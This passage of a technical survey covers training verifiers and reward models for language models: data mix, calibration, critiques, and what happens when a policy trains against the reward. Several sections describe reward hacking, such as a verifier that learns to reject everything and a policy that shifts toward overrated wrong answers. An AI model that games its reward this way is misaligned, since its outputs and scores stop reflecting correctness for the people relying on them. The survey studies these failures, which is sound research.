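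The verifier was much better when Gemini could see a reference solution while writing the critiques. Training on several critiques of each solution also made it much better, perhaps because the mistakes in individual critiques average out. On two word puzzles, where a program could write flawless critiques, the verifier chose solutions almost as well as a perfect verifier would.

A verifier built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised the share of GSM8K problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among 16 answers. On college-level mathematics, which was harder than the material it had trained on, it chose a correct answer for 56.1% of questions. An ordinary scoring model did so for 53.0%, and a single answer with no selection was correct for 47.6%. These models are old, but the comparison is still fair because every verifier chose from the same candidate answers.

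The published critiques are not always sound. For 90 minutes of editing in a 7.5-hour project, one solution divides 90 by 7.5 to get 12%. The verifier correctly flags the failure to convert 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, but it also marks the earlier sum of 7.5 hours as incorrect, then gets 7.5 hours itself. Its verdict was right, and the loss has no term that penalises the false objection.

Critiques also take a lot of computation to produce. Zhang and colleagues usually averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques of each answer. Montgomery and colleagues compared two verifiers on answers to AIME 2025, a hard school competition. One was their own 1.5-billion-parameter model with a scoring layer, and the other was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes critiques. Scoring 32 answers with their own model took 2% as much computation as writing the answers. Critiquing each answer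 once with Heimdall took about 155% as much, though much of the difference comes from Heimdall's size.

On its own, the low-compute verifier chose a correct answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a plain majority vote. Weighting the vote by the verifier's scores raised this to 68.8%. This kind of combination beat Heimdall for compute budgets up to roughly what it takes to write 35 answers, because the computation saved on critiques could go to generating more candidates. With larger budgets, extra candidates added little and critiques became the better use of computation.

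### Supervised critiques of coding agents

A coding agent's attempt to fix a bug can run to hundreds of messages, so a critique of it has far more to cover than a critique of an answer to a word problem. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to take such an attempt as input, generate an explanation of what went right or wrong, and predict whether the bug was fixed. All the attempts came from one agent, and the labels came from software tests.

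For the supervised stage, the team chose bugs that the agent had fixed in some attempts but not in others. For each bug, GPT-5.5 compared a successful attempt with a failed one and summarised why each had succeeded or failed. The team then rewrote the summaries so that each judged a single attempt, since the finished verifier would see only one. This produced 10,390 examples. Like a pairwise loss, this way of using critiques excludes bugs that the agent always or never fixed.

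Reinforcement learning followed on about 109,000 other attempts without critiques, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 otherwise. On about 43,000 attempts at bugs kept out of training, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After supervised training | 66% | 67% | 62% |
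| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

The accuracy column both understates and overstates what the supervised stage achieved. About 66% of the test attempts were successful, so a verifier that accepted everything would have matched the supervised model's accuracy while rejecting no failures. The untrained model behaved almost this way. Supervised training taught the model to follow the required format and to reject attempts, but it also made the model reject a third of the successful ones.

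Reinforcement learning recovered most of those successes and barely changed the share of failures caught. It also used more than ten times as many examples as the supervised stage and took 533 hours instead of 15, so the table can't show whether the method or the extra data caused the improvement. Hu and Chong have not tested reinforcement learning alone. On the smallest of their three sources of bugs, supervised training lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%, and the final model reached 62%, still below the 68% it would have scored by accepting everything.

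### Reading the policy's internal states

Like the phone verifier, Li and Zhu's HSRM uses internal states that the policy has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the text of each answer again. It takes the state of the policy's last layer at the end of each reasoning step, which is a list of 2,048 numbers for the smallest policy. A small network, with 2 to 3.4 million parameters depending on the policy, processes the sequence of states, averages the results and outputs a score. The network is trained with the pairwise loss.

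The policy does not change during this training. Li and Zhu sampled 64 answers to each training problem, saved the policy's internal states once, and trained the reward model on the saved copies. With only 25 GSM8K training problems, the reward model picked a correct answer from eight Qwen3-1.7B answers 83.4% of the time. Training on 500 problems raised this to 86.2%.

They compared HSRM with EORM, a text-reading verifier with about 55 million parameters, on four sets of maths problems and four sizes of Qwen3. HSRM did at least as well in 15 of the 16 combinations. With three Llama policies it led by 3 to 8 points on GSM8K and by about 4 on MATH-500. A further test on GSM8K varied only what the small network could read:

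| Input | Correct choices | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 82.2% | 0.52 |
| Internal state at the end | 86.1% | 0.69 |
| Internal states at every step | 86.3% | 0.71 |
| Internal states at every step, last four layers | 86.9% | 0.72 |
| Text and internal states, last four layers | 86.2% | 0.71 |

The text-only network ranked answers hardly better than chance. But it started from random weights and had to learn language from the solutions to 500 problems, while the internal states came from a model trained on a large part of the internet. The comparison therefore shows that a small network needs good representations, but not that the policy's states hold information about correctness that a capable model would fail to extract from the text. The capable text model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores steps, did about as well as HSRM on GSM8K and better on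 the harder sets, though HSRM used around 100,000 times less computation per answer.

The harder sets also show that the scores can add little. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with simple rules, such as taking the shortest answer or the one to which the policy gave the highest probability. Averaged over the 16 combinations, HSRM beat the best such rule by only 0.6 points, though the comparison favors the rules because Li and Zhu chose the best one for each combination after seeing the results. On AIME problems, HSRM won once, tied twice and lost once, with training data from just 20 problems. On MATH-500 with the largest Qwen3 policy, its ranking score was 0.54. With the smallest Llama policy, 61% of the MATH-500 problems had a correct answer among the eight candidates, and HSRM picked one for 30%.

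When a policy thinks at length before answering, the reward model works better if it ignores the thinking. With Qwen3-4B, HSRM's ranking score was 0.67 when it used the whole text and 0.88 when it used only the final answer. Li and Zhu suggest that a state in the middle of the thinking may reflect a mistake that the policy later corrects. Montgomery and colleagues also removed the thinking before scoring.

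A reward model like this is specific to one policy. Training the policy changes its internal states, so the reward model would probably need retraining each time. That makes it better suited to best-of-N with a fixed policy than to reinforcement learning.

### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, begin with a task that needs no marks at all. Their reward model, POLAR, reads a prompt and two answers, and returns a high score if the answers seem to come from the same policy. For each prompt, one policy writes two answers, a₁ and a₂, and another policy writes b. The loss is

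−log σ(r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b))

Labelling the text takes no extra work, because the team already knows which model wrote each piece. The team used 184 language models and training checkpoints to generate 3.6 trillion tokens of text, and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 912 processors for 175 hours. The team reasoned that reinforcement learning moves a policy towards some better target policy, so a model that can measure the distance between two policies could guide the move.

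Human judgement comes second. For 150,000 prompts, people ranked three answers. The best one serves as a reference, and the model learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst:

−log σ(r(best, second) − r(best, worst))

This stage took half an hour on 16 processors. Before it, the smaller version of POLAR predicted human preferences 66.3% of the time, about the same as a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning (65.5%). Afterwards it reached 74.0%. POLAR evidently needed the rankings to learn to judge answers, because recognising who wrote an answer is a different task.

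The first stage showed its value when policies trained on the scores. Dou and colleagues averaged the results of one such policy, InternLM3-8B, over 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only, no reference answer | 59.7 |
| Human rankings only, with reference answer | 60.8 |
| POLAR: both stages, with reference answer | 63.2 |

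Pre-training added 2.4 points, and the reference answers added about one. The references came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but they alone don't explain the result, since training the policy to imitate them directly left its average at 56.4.

POLAR's main limitation as a verifier is that it needs a reference answer, and for many new questions nobody has a good one yet. A published example also shows how strongly the reference's wording affects the score. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-line answer of 3. An identical answer scored 0.7, a correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.5, and a one-line answer of 2 scored −9.5. Both correct answers outscored the wrong one, but the gap between them was 7.2 points, while the second was only 3 points above the wrong answer. An answer that counted two and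 then concluded 3, much as answer D reaches 7, scored −9.3, which is encouraging, although the team chose the example.

POLAR is therefore an expensive alternative to sampling and marking one policy's answers. A team would probably download a model like this and fine-tune it on their own marks rather than repeat the first stage. Dou and colleagues tested it with human rankings, so we don't yet know how much it would help a verifier of final answers.

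### Whose weights to start from

A team that trains a reward model on its own labels usually starts from existing weights, commonly a copy of the policy after supervised training (*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, 2025). Cobbe and colleagues found a slight benefit from starting this way. Malik and colleagues provide a stronger reason for teams that plan to use reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the policy improved much less when the reward model came from a different base model.

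Models are lenient towards their own mistakes, which is a reason not to start the reward model from the policy. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions. Their judges were prompted rather than trained on marked answers. Training may remove some of the leniency, since it shows the model its own mistakes labelled "wrong", but none of these studies measured how much remains.

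The starting model's skill at the task also matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters were better at maths than ones built from Llama models with 70 billion, and Qwen models were already known for being good at maths. *Generative Verifiers* used Gemma models to check Gemini's answers, so a reward model for best-of-N doesn't have to share the policy's weights. A reasonable plan is to start from the policy's weights for reinforcement learning, and for best-of-N to compare that starting point with the strongest model from another family that the budget allows.

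### Memorised answers and ignored questions

A reward model can fit its labels by memorising final answers, as the GSM8K verifiers did when trained on too few problems. Whether the team notices depends on how it chooses its validation set. If it holds out a random fifth of all answers, almost every held-out answer will belong to a problem with other answers in the training set, so a model that has memorised final answers will still score well on validation.

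All the answers to a problem therefore have to go on the same side of the split. Bondarenko and colleagues held out 2.5% of their questions, Li and Zhu held out 20% of their training problems, and Zhang and colleagues held out 128 problems. The last two teams used the held-out problems to decide which checkpoint to keep. The validation score should also measure how well the reward model does the task it is meant for, so a team that plans to use it for best-of-N should check how often it picks a correct answer.

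Malik and colleagues found that training for only one pass through the data, as many teams do to limit memorisation, is too cautious as a general rule. Eight of their eighteen best reward models had trained for two passes, and a second pass did not in itself make the models worse for reinforcement learning. However, their data consisted of preferences on varied prompts, which have no single final answer to memorise. The risk is greater with many answers to each of a few maths problems, and performance on held-out problems is the best guide to when to stop.

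Splitting by problem won't reveal every shortcut. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question from the input hardly changed reward models' scores or rankings. Their scores seem to have depended mainly on whether a solution was internally consistent. A model that scores this way could miss the error in answer C, which multiplies 4 by 6 and divides by 2. The arithmetic is correct, and the solution would be right if the baker had sold nothing, so the error is detectable only by checking the solution against the question.

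A team can test for this by changing the question and keeping the answers the same. If the baker sells no rolls, C becomes correct and A becomes wrong, so their scores should swap. The altered questions could also serve as training data. The paper proposes something similar, training on counterfactual examples, but does not report trying it.

Similar problems can also leak across a careful split. A second question about a baker with 5 trays counts as a different problem, but a model that has memorised the solution pattern will do well on it. Montgomery and colleagues removed training problems whose wording closely matched a test question. Hu and Chong chose their test bugs at random, so bugs from one software project can fall on both sides of the split. Their 78% measures performance on new bugs, many of them probably in familiar projects. To measure how its verifier does on unfamiliar projects,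 a team would have to hold out whole projects.

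## Choosing the mix of correct and incorrect examples

The mix of correct and incorrect sampled answers is rarely convenient, because it depends on how hard the collected problems are. It also changes as the policy improves. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned to solve problems and to check its own solutions. As it got better at solving, correct solutions came to make up most of the examples on which its checks earned a reward. A team can train the reward model on the mix it gets, or change that mix by dropping, repeating or reweighting examples.

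### Balanced overall, lopsided on most problems

Suppose a policy answers three problems 16 times each:

| Problem | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 | 1 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 |
| Hard | 1 | 15 |

The set is balanced overall, with 24 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, but a reward model could still score answers by difficulty alone. It would give every answer to the easy problem 0.94, every answer to the medium one 0.50 and every answer to the hard one 0.06.

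Balancing correct and wrong answers within each problem removes this shortcut, but each way of doing it has a drawback. Keeping one correct and one wrong answer per problem leaves only 6 of the 48. Keeping as many equal pairs as possible leaves 20, but 16 of those belong to the medium problem, so the set contains little about easy or hard ones. The team could instead keep all 48 and weight them so that the correct and wrong answers to each problem count equally. The one wrong answer to the easy problem would then count as much as all 15 correct ones combined, so a mistake in its label would do a lot of damage.

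Problems whose answers are all correct or all incorrect can't be balanced. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a verifier by reinforcement learning on 16 solutions per problem, with and without these problems. With them removed, the verifier's accuracy on a 2024 competition rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. A run that kept them did worse, and the gap widened as training went on. Shi and Jin attribute the worse result to the same shortcut.

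### Difficulty, length and source

A training set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to every problem can still have too few hard problems. Correct answers to hard problems are especially valuable because verifiers tend to reject them. *Variation in Verification* measured this tendency in 15 verifiers and found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how well they rejected wrong answers. Those verifiers had no special training on the answers, so the pattern can appear even without a skewed training set.

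A reward model can also use length as a shortcut. If a policy's failed attempts tend to be longer than its successful ones, the reward model can do well by preferring short answers. Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem will show whether this is a risk.

The source of an answer is a more serious problem when a team mixes answers from several models. If a strong model wrote most of the correct answers and a weak one most of the wrong ones, the reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) gives an example in which a verifier learned from the solutions of a "helpful" model, rewarded for correct solutions, and a "sneaky" one, rewarded for wrong solutions that looked convincing. Throughout one training run, separate classifiers could tell the two models' solutions apart, largely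 by surface features, so the verifier could have learned the same cues instead of checking the reasoning. The safest arrangement is for every source to supply both correct and wrong answers, ideally to the same problems.

### What resampling does to a score

Changing the share of correct answers in the training set changes what the scores mean. If a team trains a reward model on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, then uses it where only 20% of answers are correct, the scores will be too high. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

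The *odds* that an answer is correct are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the product of two numbers. One is the ratio of correct to wrong answers in the whole set. The other is how much more often an answer like this one occurs among correct answers than among wrong ones. Resampling changes only the ratio of correct to wrong answers, so

odds in use = odds in training × [s_use / (1 − s_use)] / [s_train / (1 − s_train)]

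where s_train and s_use are the shares of correct answers in training and in use. Here the multiplier is (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 0.25. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 1, so the true probability is 0.5. A score of 0.5 falls to 0.2, and one of 0.95 to 0.83.

If the model turns a raw score into a probability, multiplying the odds by 0.25 is the same as adding log 0.25, or about −1.39, to every raw score. The order of the answers stays the same, so best-of-N picks the same answer with or without the correction.

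Correcting the scores can change which answer wins a vote weighted by them. Suppose one answer scores 0.80, and two others that agree score 0.45 each. The pair wins 0.90 to 0.80 before correction, but the single answer wins 0.50 to 0.34 afterwards. Correction also matters when a system declines to answer if the best score is below a threshold.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) may be an example of the error. The method trains a model to verify its own answers without an answer key. For each problem, it treats the most common answer as correct and the rarest as wrong, and it trains on equal numbers of checks of each. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were right 86.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 58.8% of the time on a harder competition. The model solved 15% of the competition problems at the first attempt, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been right about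 85% of the time. Training on equal classes could make a verifier accept this many wrong solutions, though the competition's solutions are also harder to check. The wrong examples may also have been too easy, since the rarest answer is often a one-off slip rather than a mistake the model keeps making.

The formula assumes that only the proportions of correct and incorrect answers differ between training and use. If the incorrect answers are also of a different kind, no single multiplier will fix the scores.

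### Testing different ratios on coding agents

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix directly. The team collected more than 400,000 attempts at fixing software bugs from three models: Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. An attempt counted as correct if it passed the tests supplied with the bug. The team dropped bugs that no attempt had fixed, because their tests were often too strict or their descriptions too vague. They also removed incomplete and malformed attempts, which left about 100,000. The reward model, built from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scores attempts in the same yes-or-no format as the SWE-Lego verifier.

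The team judged it by how many of 500 test bugs it fixed when choosing among 32 attempts, and by two other measures. The first is *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = P(score of a correct answer > score of a wrong answer)

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The other is *expected calibration error*, which measures how far scores are from true success rates. The team sorted the attempts into ten groups by score and computed

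calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share correct − average score|

If 60% of the answers have an average score of 0.9, but only 70% of them are correct, their scores are too high by 0.2 on average. If the scores for the other 40% are accurate, the overall error is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

Both measures can mislead when they pool answers to different problems. In the example with three problems, the model that recognises only difficulty has an AUC of 0.89 and a calibration error of zero, yet it can't choose between two answers to the same problem. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) computes AUC separately for each problem because its search method needs answers in the right order but doesn't need calibrated scores. Shum and colleagues pooled all 16,000 test attempts, so part of their AUC may reflect how well the model recognises easy bugs.

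With the total amount of training data fixed, the results for different ratios of successful to failed attempts were:

| Successes : failures | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Best of 32: Flash | Best of 32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
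| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The ratio of correct to incorrect examples had little effect on how well the reward model chose among attempts. The best and worst ratios differed by 9 fixed bugs out of 500 for Flash and 12 for Max, and the best ratio for Max was 1:4. The ratio affected calibration far more. On Max's attempts, the model trained at 1:8 had more than four times the calibration error of the model trained at 2:1, but the attempts it chose fixed only two fewer bugs.

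Shum and colleagues chose a 2:1 ratio of successful to failed attempts, partly because it needs fewer failed attempts. They had too few successful attempts to try a higher ratio. Because the total number of attempts was fixed, the 2:1 model was trained on six times as many successful attempts as the 1:8 model, which may explain some of its slightly higher AUC.

### How much of the table the formula explains

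On a single attempt, Flash fixes 51.6% of the test bugs and Max 67.0%. If these are the shares of correct answers in use, the resampling formula limits how large the calibration error should be. For a reward model that is calibrated on its own training mix, the error in use is

|s_use − s_train| × (1 − d)

where d is the average score of correct answers minus the average score of wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart has a d of 0, and its error equals the whole difference between the two shares. A perfect model has a d of 1 and no error. The change of mix therefore can't account for an error larger than |s_use − s_train|:

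| Successes : failures | Share correct in training | Flash: largest error explained | Flash: measured | Max: largest error explained | Max: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.151 | 0.080 | 0.003 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.016 | 0.132 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.183 | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.316 | 0.185 | 0.470 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.405 | 0.349 | 0.559 | 0.541 |

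The formula correctly predicts the broad pattern. The 1:8 mix is furthest from both agents' success rates and gives the worst calibration. The mixes with more failures than successes also produce larger errors for Max, the more successful of the two agents.

But four of the ten measured errors are above the limit. The 1:1 mix almost matches Flash's success rate and the 2:1 mix almost matches Max's, yet both models have errors above 0.12. The 1:2 models also exceed the limit for both agents and are worse calibrated than the 1:4 models, even though 1:4 is further from both agents' success rates.

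Something other than the class mix must therefore contribute. The reward models may have been overconfident even on their own training mix, and the training and test bugs came from different collections. The table also appears to show one training run per ratio, so some of the variation between ratios could be chance. Its errors are for uncorrected scores, so they don't establish whether a 1:8 model with corrected scores would be worse than a 2:1 model. A team that needs calibrated scores should check their calibration on fresh answers instead of relying on the formula alone.

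### More data, more sources and longer inputs

The amount of data mattered more than the ratio of correct to incorrect examples. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved. Beyond about 25,000, extra data did little to improve the choice of attempts but continued to improve calibration. With 500 training examples, the calibration error was 0.481, seven times the error with 100,000.

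The team also compared training on the agent's own attempts, on Claude's, and on both. Training on both gave the highest AUC for each agent, 0.804 for Flash and 0.751 for Max, about two points above either source alone. But when choosing among Max's attempts, the reward model trained on both did slightly worse than the one trained only on Max's own, at 70.2% against 71.0%. This fits the mixed evidence from maths and robotics on whether a reward model needs to be trained on the policy's own answers.

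A short input limit would also bias the training set, because it would leave out long attempts, which tend to come from harder bugs. In testing, a reward model with a limit of 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5%, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 67.4% to 73.0%.

The finished model, which could read 256,000 tokens, raised Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 attempts.

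### Equal at selection, very different in training

Two of the team's early reward models, A and B, were almost equally good at selection, raising the share of bugs fixed by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the team used them as rewards for reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with A, but its training became unstable and collapsed with B.

B's AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its calibration error was about three times as large. B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. Best-of-N uses only the attempt that scores highest, so errors in ranking the others don't change the result. But reinforcement learning uses every score, so each failed attempt that outscores a successful one pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

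The gap in AUC between A and B probably owes more to the sources of their training data than to the class mix. Both had 20,000 examples, but A's came from several models and several collections of bugs, while B's came from Claude alone and a single collection. A learned from a 2:1 mix and B from 1:4, but in the controlled comparison, moving from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered AUC by less than 0.02, far less than the gap between A and B.

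Poor calibration may not have caused the collapse either. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same bug, so an error that raised them all equally would cancel out, but an error that ranked failures above successes would not.

In the main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined the reward model's score with the test results. The reward was 1 plus the score if the tests passed, the score alone if they failed, and the score minus 0.5 if the agent never finished. The trained agent fixed 54.8% of the bugs, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. An agent trained on the score alone improved faster at first but ended with a weaker result.

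### When the verifier learns to reject everything

An unbalanced mix can do more damage when the verifier is trained with reinforcement learning. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to write a critique and then answer "true" or "false", and rewarded only the right verdict. About 75% of the solutions in their data were wrong, and the verifier soon began to answer "false" almost every time. The problem disappeared when the team sampled equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

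The team calls this reward hacking. For example, suppose an untrained verifier is right about 65% of the time on both correct and wrong solutions. If 75% of the solutions are wrong, it would get more reward by always answering "false", which is right 75% of the time. If half are wrong, always giving the same answer is right only half of the time, so the verifier would get more reward by checking the solution.

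Supervised training with cross-entropy is less vulnerable to an imbalanced mix than training with a reward for the verdict. Cross-entropy trains the model to score a solution with a 40% chance of being correct above one with a 10% chance. A reward for the verdict treats the two alike, because "false" is the better answer for both. A verifier that rarely gives a solution more than a 50% chance of being correct can therefore maximize its expected reward by almost always answering "false".

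In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare answers to science questions with a reference, which can be difficult when the same formula has many forms. They too used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers during reinforcement learning, so that the model would not rely on which label was more common. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.3% on their test, against 84.9% for GPT-5, but they did not test the effect of balancing separately.

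A direct comparison comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*. They trained one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions, and chose the solutions to judge in three ways:

| Solutions used to train the judge | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Random sample, mostly wrong | 74.9% |
| Random sample, with rewards adjusted for class | 77.4% |
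| One correct and one wrong solution per problem | 78.6% |

The adjusted rewards keep every solution but pay more for right verdicts on the rarer class. If e is the share of correct solutions, a right verdict earns

0.35 / e for a correct solution, or 0.35 / (1 − e) for a wrong one

If 20% of solutions are correct, these rewards are 1.75 and 0.44. Always answering "true" and always answering "false" then each earn 0.35 on average, so neither has an advantage.

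About two-thirds of the total gain came from balancing the classes through the rewards. The rest came with choosing a pair from the same problem, which also removes problems where every solution has the same mark. However, both methods had an advantage on the test because it also contained one correct and one wrong solution per problem.

The adjusted rewards also change the meaning of a verdict. A verifier earns more by answering "true" whenever

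p / (1 − p) > e / (1 − e)

which simply means that p is greater than e. With 20% correct solutions, it should accept one that has only a 30% chance of being correct. "True" now means "more likely to be correct than average", much as an uncorrected score from balanced training does.

Equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples may still affect training unequally. Yang and colleagues, who trained the ProofVerifier models, noticed that their verifiers at first tended to accept proofs after a short, superficial check. One common training formula averages over the tokens of each response, which gives each token in a short response more weight, so the short acceptances that happened to be right had a disproportionate effect. Another formula favoured long, repetitive responses. The team had to balance the weights of the tokens as well as the labels.

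### Step labels lean the other way

A dataset can have too few correct solutions and too many correct steps at the same time. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled dataset, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions end correctly. A wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake, such as the multiplication of 4 by 6 in answer B. The team also deliberately kept the share of correct solutions low by mostly sending labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers. In the small first phase, before this selection began, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly.

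Wrong steps are probably even rarer than these figures suggest. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so each solution contributed at most one. That phase produced about 760,000 labels on at most 75,000 solutions, so wrong steps make up at most about 10% of them. Most of the steps not counted as correct must therefore have been marked neutral.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that this imbalance teaches reward models to accept wrong steps. Its method, PRISM, trains on pairs of a right and a wrong next step after the same beginning. The human labels yield about 26,000 pairs. PRISM raises this to about 220,000 by also pairing right steps with later steps from the same solution, which it treats as wrong because they come too early. In answer A, the right step after 4 × 6 = 24 is 24 − 10 = 14. PRISM could pair it with 14 ÷ 2 = 7, which is correct arithmetic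 but uses the 14 before it has been calculated. PRISM then drops the pairs in which the model already scores the wrong step higher, and trains on the rest from easy to hard.

The results on a test of individual steps were:

| Reward model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before PRISM | 69.3% | 95.4% |
| After PRISM | 47.1% | 87.3% |

Accepting wrong answers can be worse than rejecting correct ones. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and a yes-or-no verifier accepts all of them along with 10% of the wrong ones. A randomly chosen accepted answer will be correct only 71% of the time, however many answers the policy samples. If the verifier instead rejects half of the correct answers but accepts no wrong ones, every accepted answer is correct, and the system only needs more samples to find one.

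The evidence that class imbalance causes the leniency is weaker. PRISM improved the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on their own filtered labels, so the mix in PRM800K can't be the direct cause of that model's errors. PRISM also changes the loss, the examples and their order at once. Dropping the pairs that the model gets most wrong is an odd choice for a method meant to correct overrated steps, although the paper argues that these pairs are too hard to learn from.

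Lightman and colleagues trained the reward model that predicted whether whole answers were correct on 100 sampled solutions per problem, without rebalancing correct and incorrect ones. They avoided training it on the PRM800K solutions alone because those were heavily skewed towards wrong answers, and adding random samples to them did not help. For step labels, they accepted a skewed set of solutions because it contained more informative mistakes. Their smaller experiments, in which convincing wrong answers made up at least 80% of the chosen solutions, suggest that this benefit outweighed the skew.

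They also adjusted for bias without changing the data. When their large reward model supplied labels for smaller ones, it was slightly biased towards labelling steps correct. They therefore counted a step as wrong if the model gave "wrong" a probability above 20%, instead of the usual 50%. This has the same effect as multiplying the odds of "wrong" by four.

### Correcting, reweighting or discarding

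Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled answers, of which 2,000 are correct. Balancing the classes by discarding wrong answers would leave 4,000 examples and remove three-quarters of the wrong ones. This is a poor choice if the labels were expensive or the mistakes are varied. A reward model trained with supervised learning can usually use all 10,000 answers.

Best-of-N doesn't need corrected scores, because only their order within a problem matters. If the system has to decline questions or compare scores across problems, the team can correct the scores afterwards using a random sample of recent answers with reliable labels. They add a constant to every raw score so that the average probability matches the share of correct answers in the sample. This takes little work and can be repeated whenever the policy changes. If scores are too high for some kinds of answer and too low for others, a single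 constant isn't enough, and the training data probably needs to change.

Reweighting helps when the rarer class would otherwise have too little influence. To give the classes equal weight here, each correct answer would count 2.5 times and each wrong one 0.625 times. The scores would still need the odds correction, since the model would learn as if half the answers were correct. Large weights also magnify labelling errors, a particular risk on very hard problems, where most of the "correct" labels can be false. Pairing one "correct" answer with one wrong answer on such problems has the same drawback, so the team should check those rare successes before relying on them.

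Discarding makes sense when the extra examples add little. Sixteen copies of the same wrong answer can be cut to a few, and long coding sessions may take too much compute to train on in full. Discarding is also a simple safeguard when a verifier is trained with a reward for its verdicts, because an unbalanced mix can make it stop checking the answers. The team should still set aside a random, unbalanced sample before discarding anything, because a balanced test set doesn't measure how the verifier will behave on the answers it will receive in use.

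## What happens when the policy trains against the reward model

A reward model can be accurate on the answers it learned from and still mislead the policy later. Its test set has the same mix of answers as the original policy's output. Training the policy against the reward model changes that mix by making high-scoring answers more common, including wrong ones.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and score 0.9, and another 49% are wrong and score 0.1. The last 1% are wrong but score 1.0, because they end with a confident line that the reward model overrates. Across all of these answers, the reward model looks excellent, since it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 98% of the time.

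The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used keeps the policy close to its starting point, with β setting its strength. The policy that earns the most under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by

exp(r / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score. In the example this gives:

| Strength of the penalty | Correct | Wrong, with the confident line | Other wrong answers | Average score |
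|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| β = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.90 |
| β = 0.02 | 25% | 75% | under 0.1% | 0.97 |

Training works well with the strong penalty. With the weak one, the average score rises further, but three-quarters of the answers become wrong. Rare, overrated answers probably also caused the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

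The policy may also begin to write answers unlike any in the labelled set, and the reward model's scores for those answers are little more than guesses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows theoretically that, even with unlimited preference pairs, the reward model that fits them best depends on which policy wrote the answers, so a team has to retrain it when the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite one case in which a step-scoring reward model lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

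### Retraining on the new policy's answers

The usual remedy is to repeat the whole labelling procedure with the current policy:

1. Sample new answers from the policy.
2. Score them with the answer checker, tests or judges that produced the first labels.
3. Have people check a random sample of the accepted and rejected answers, along with some of those that the reward model scores highest.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and retrain the reward model.
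5. Test it on fresh answers to problems outside the training set, then resume training the policy.

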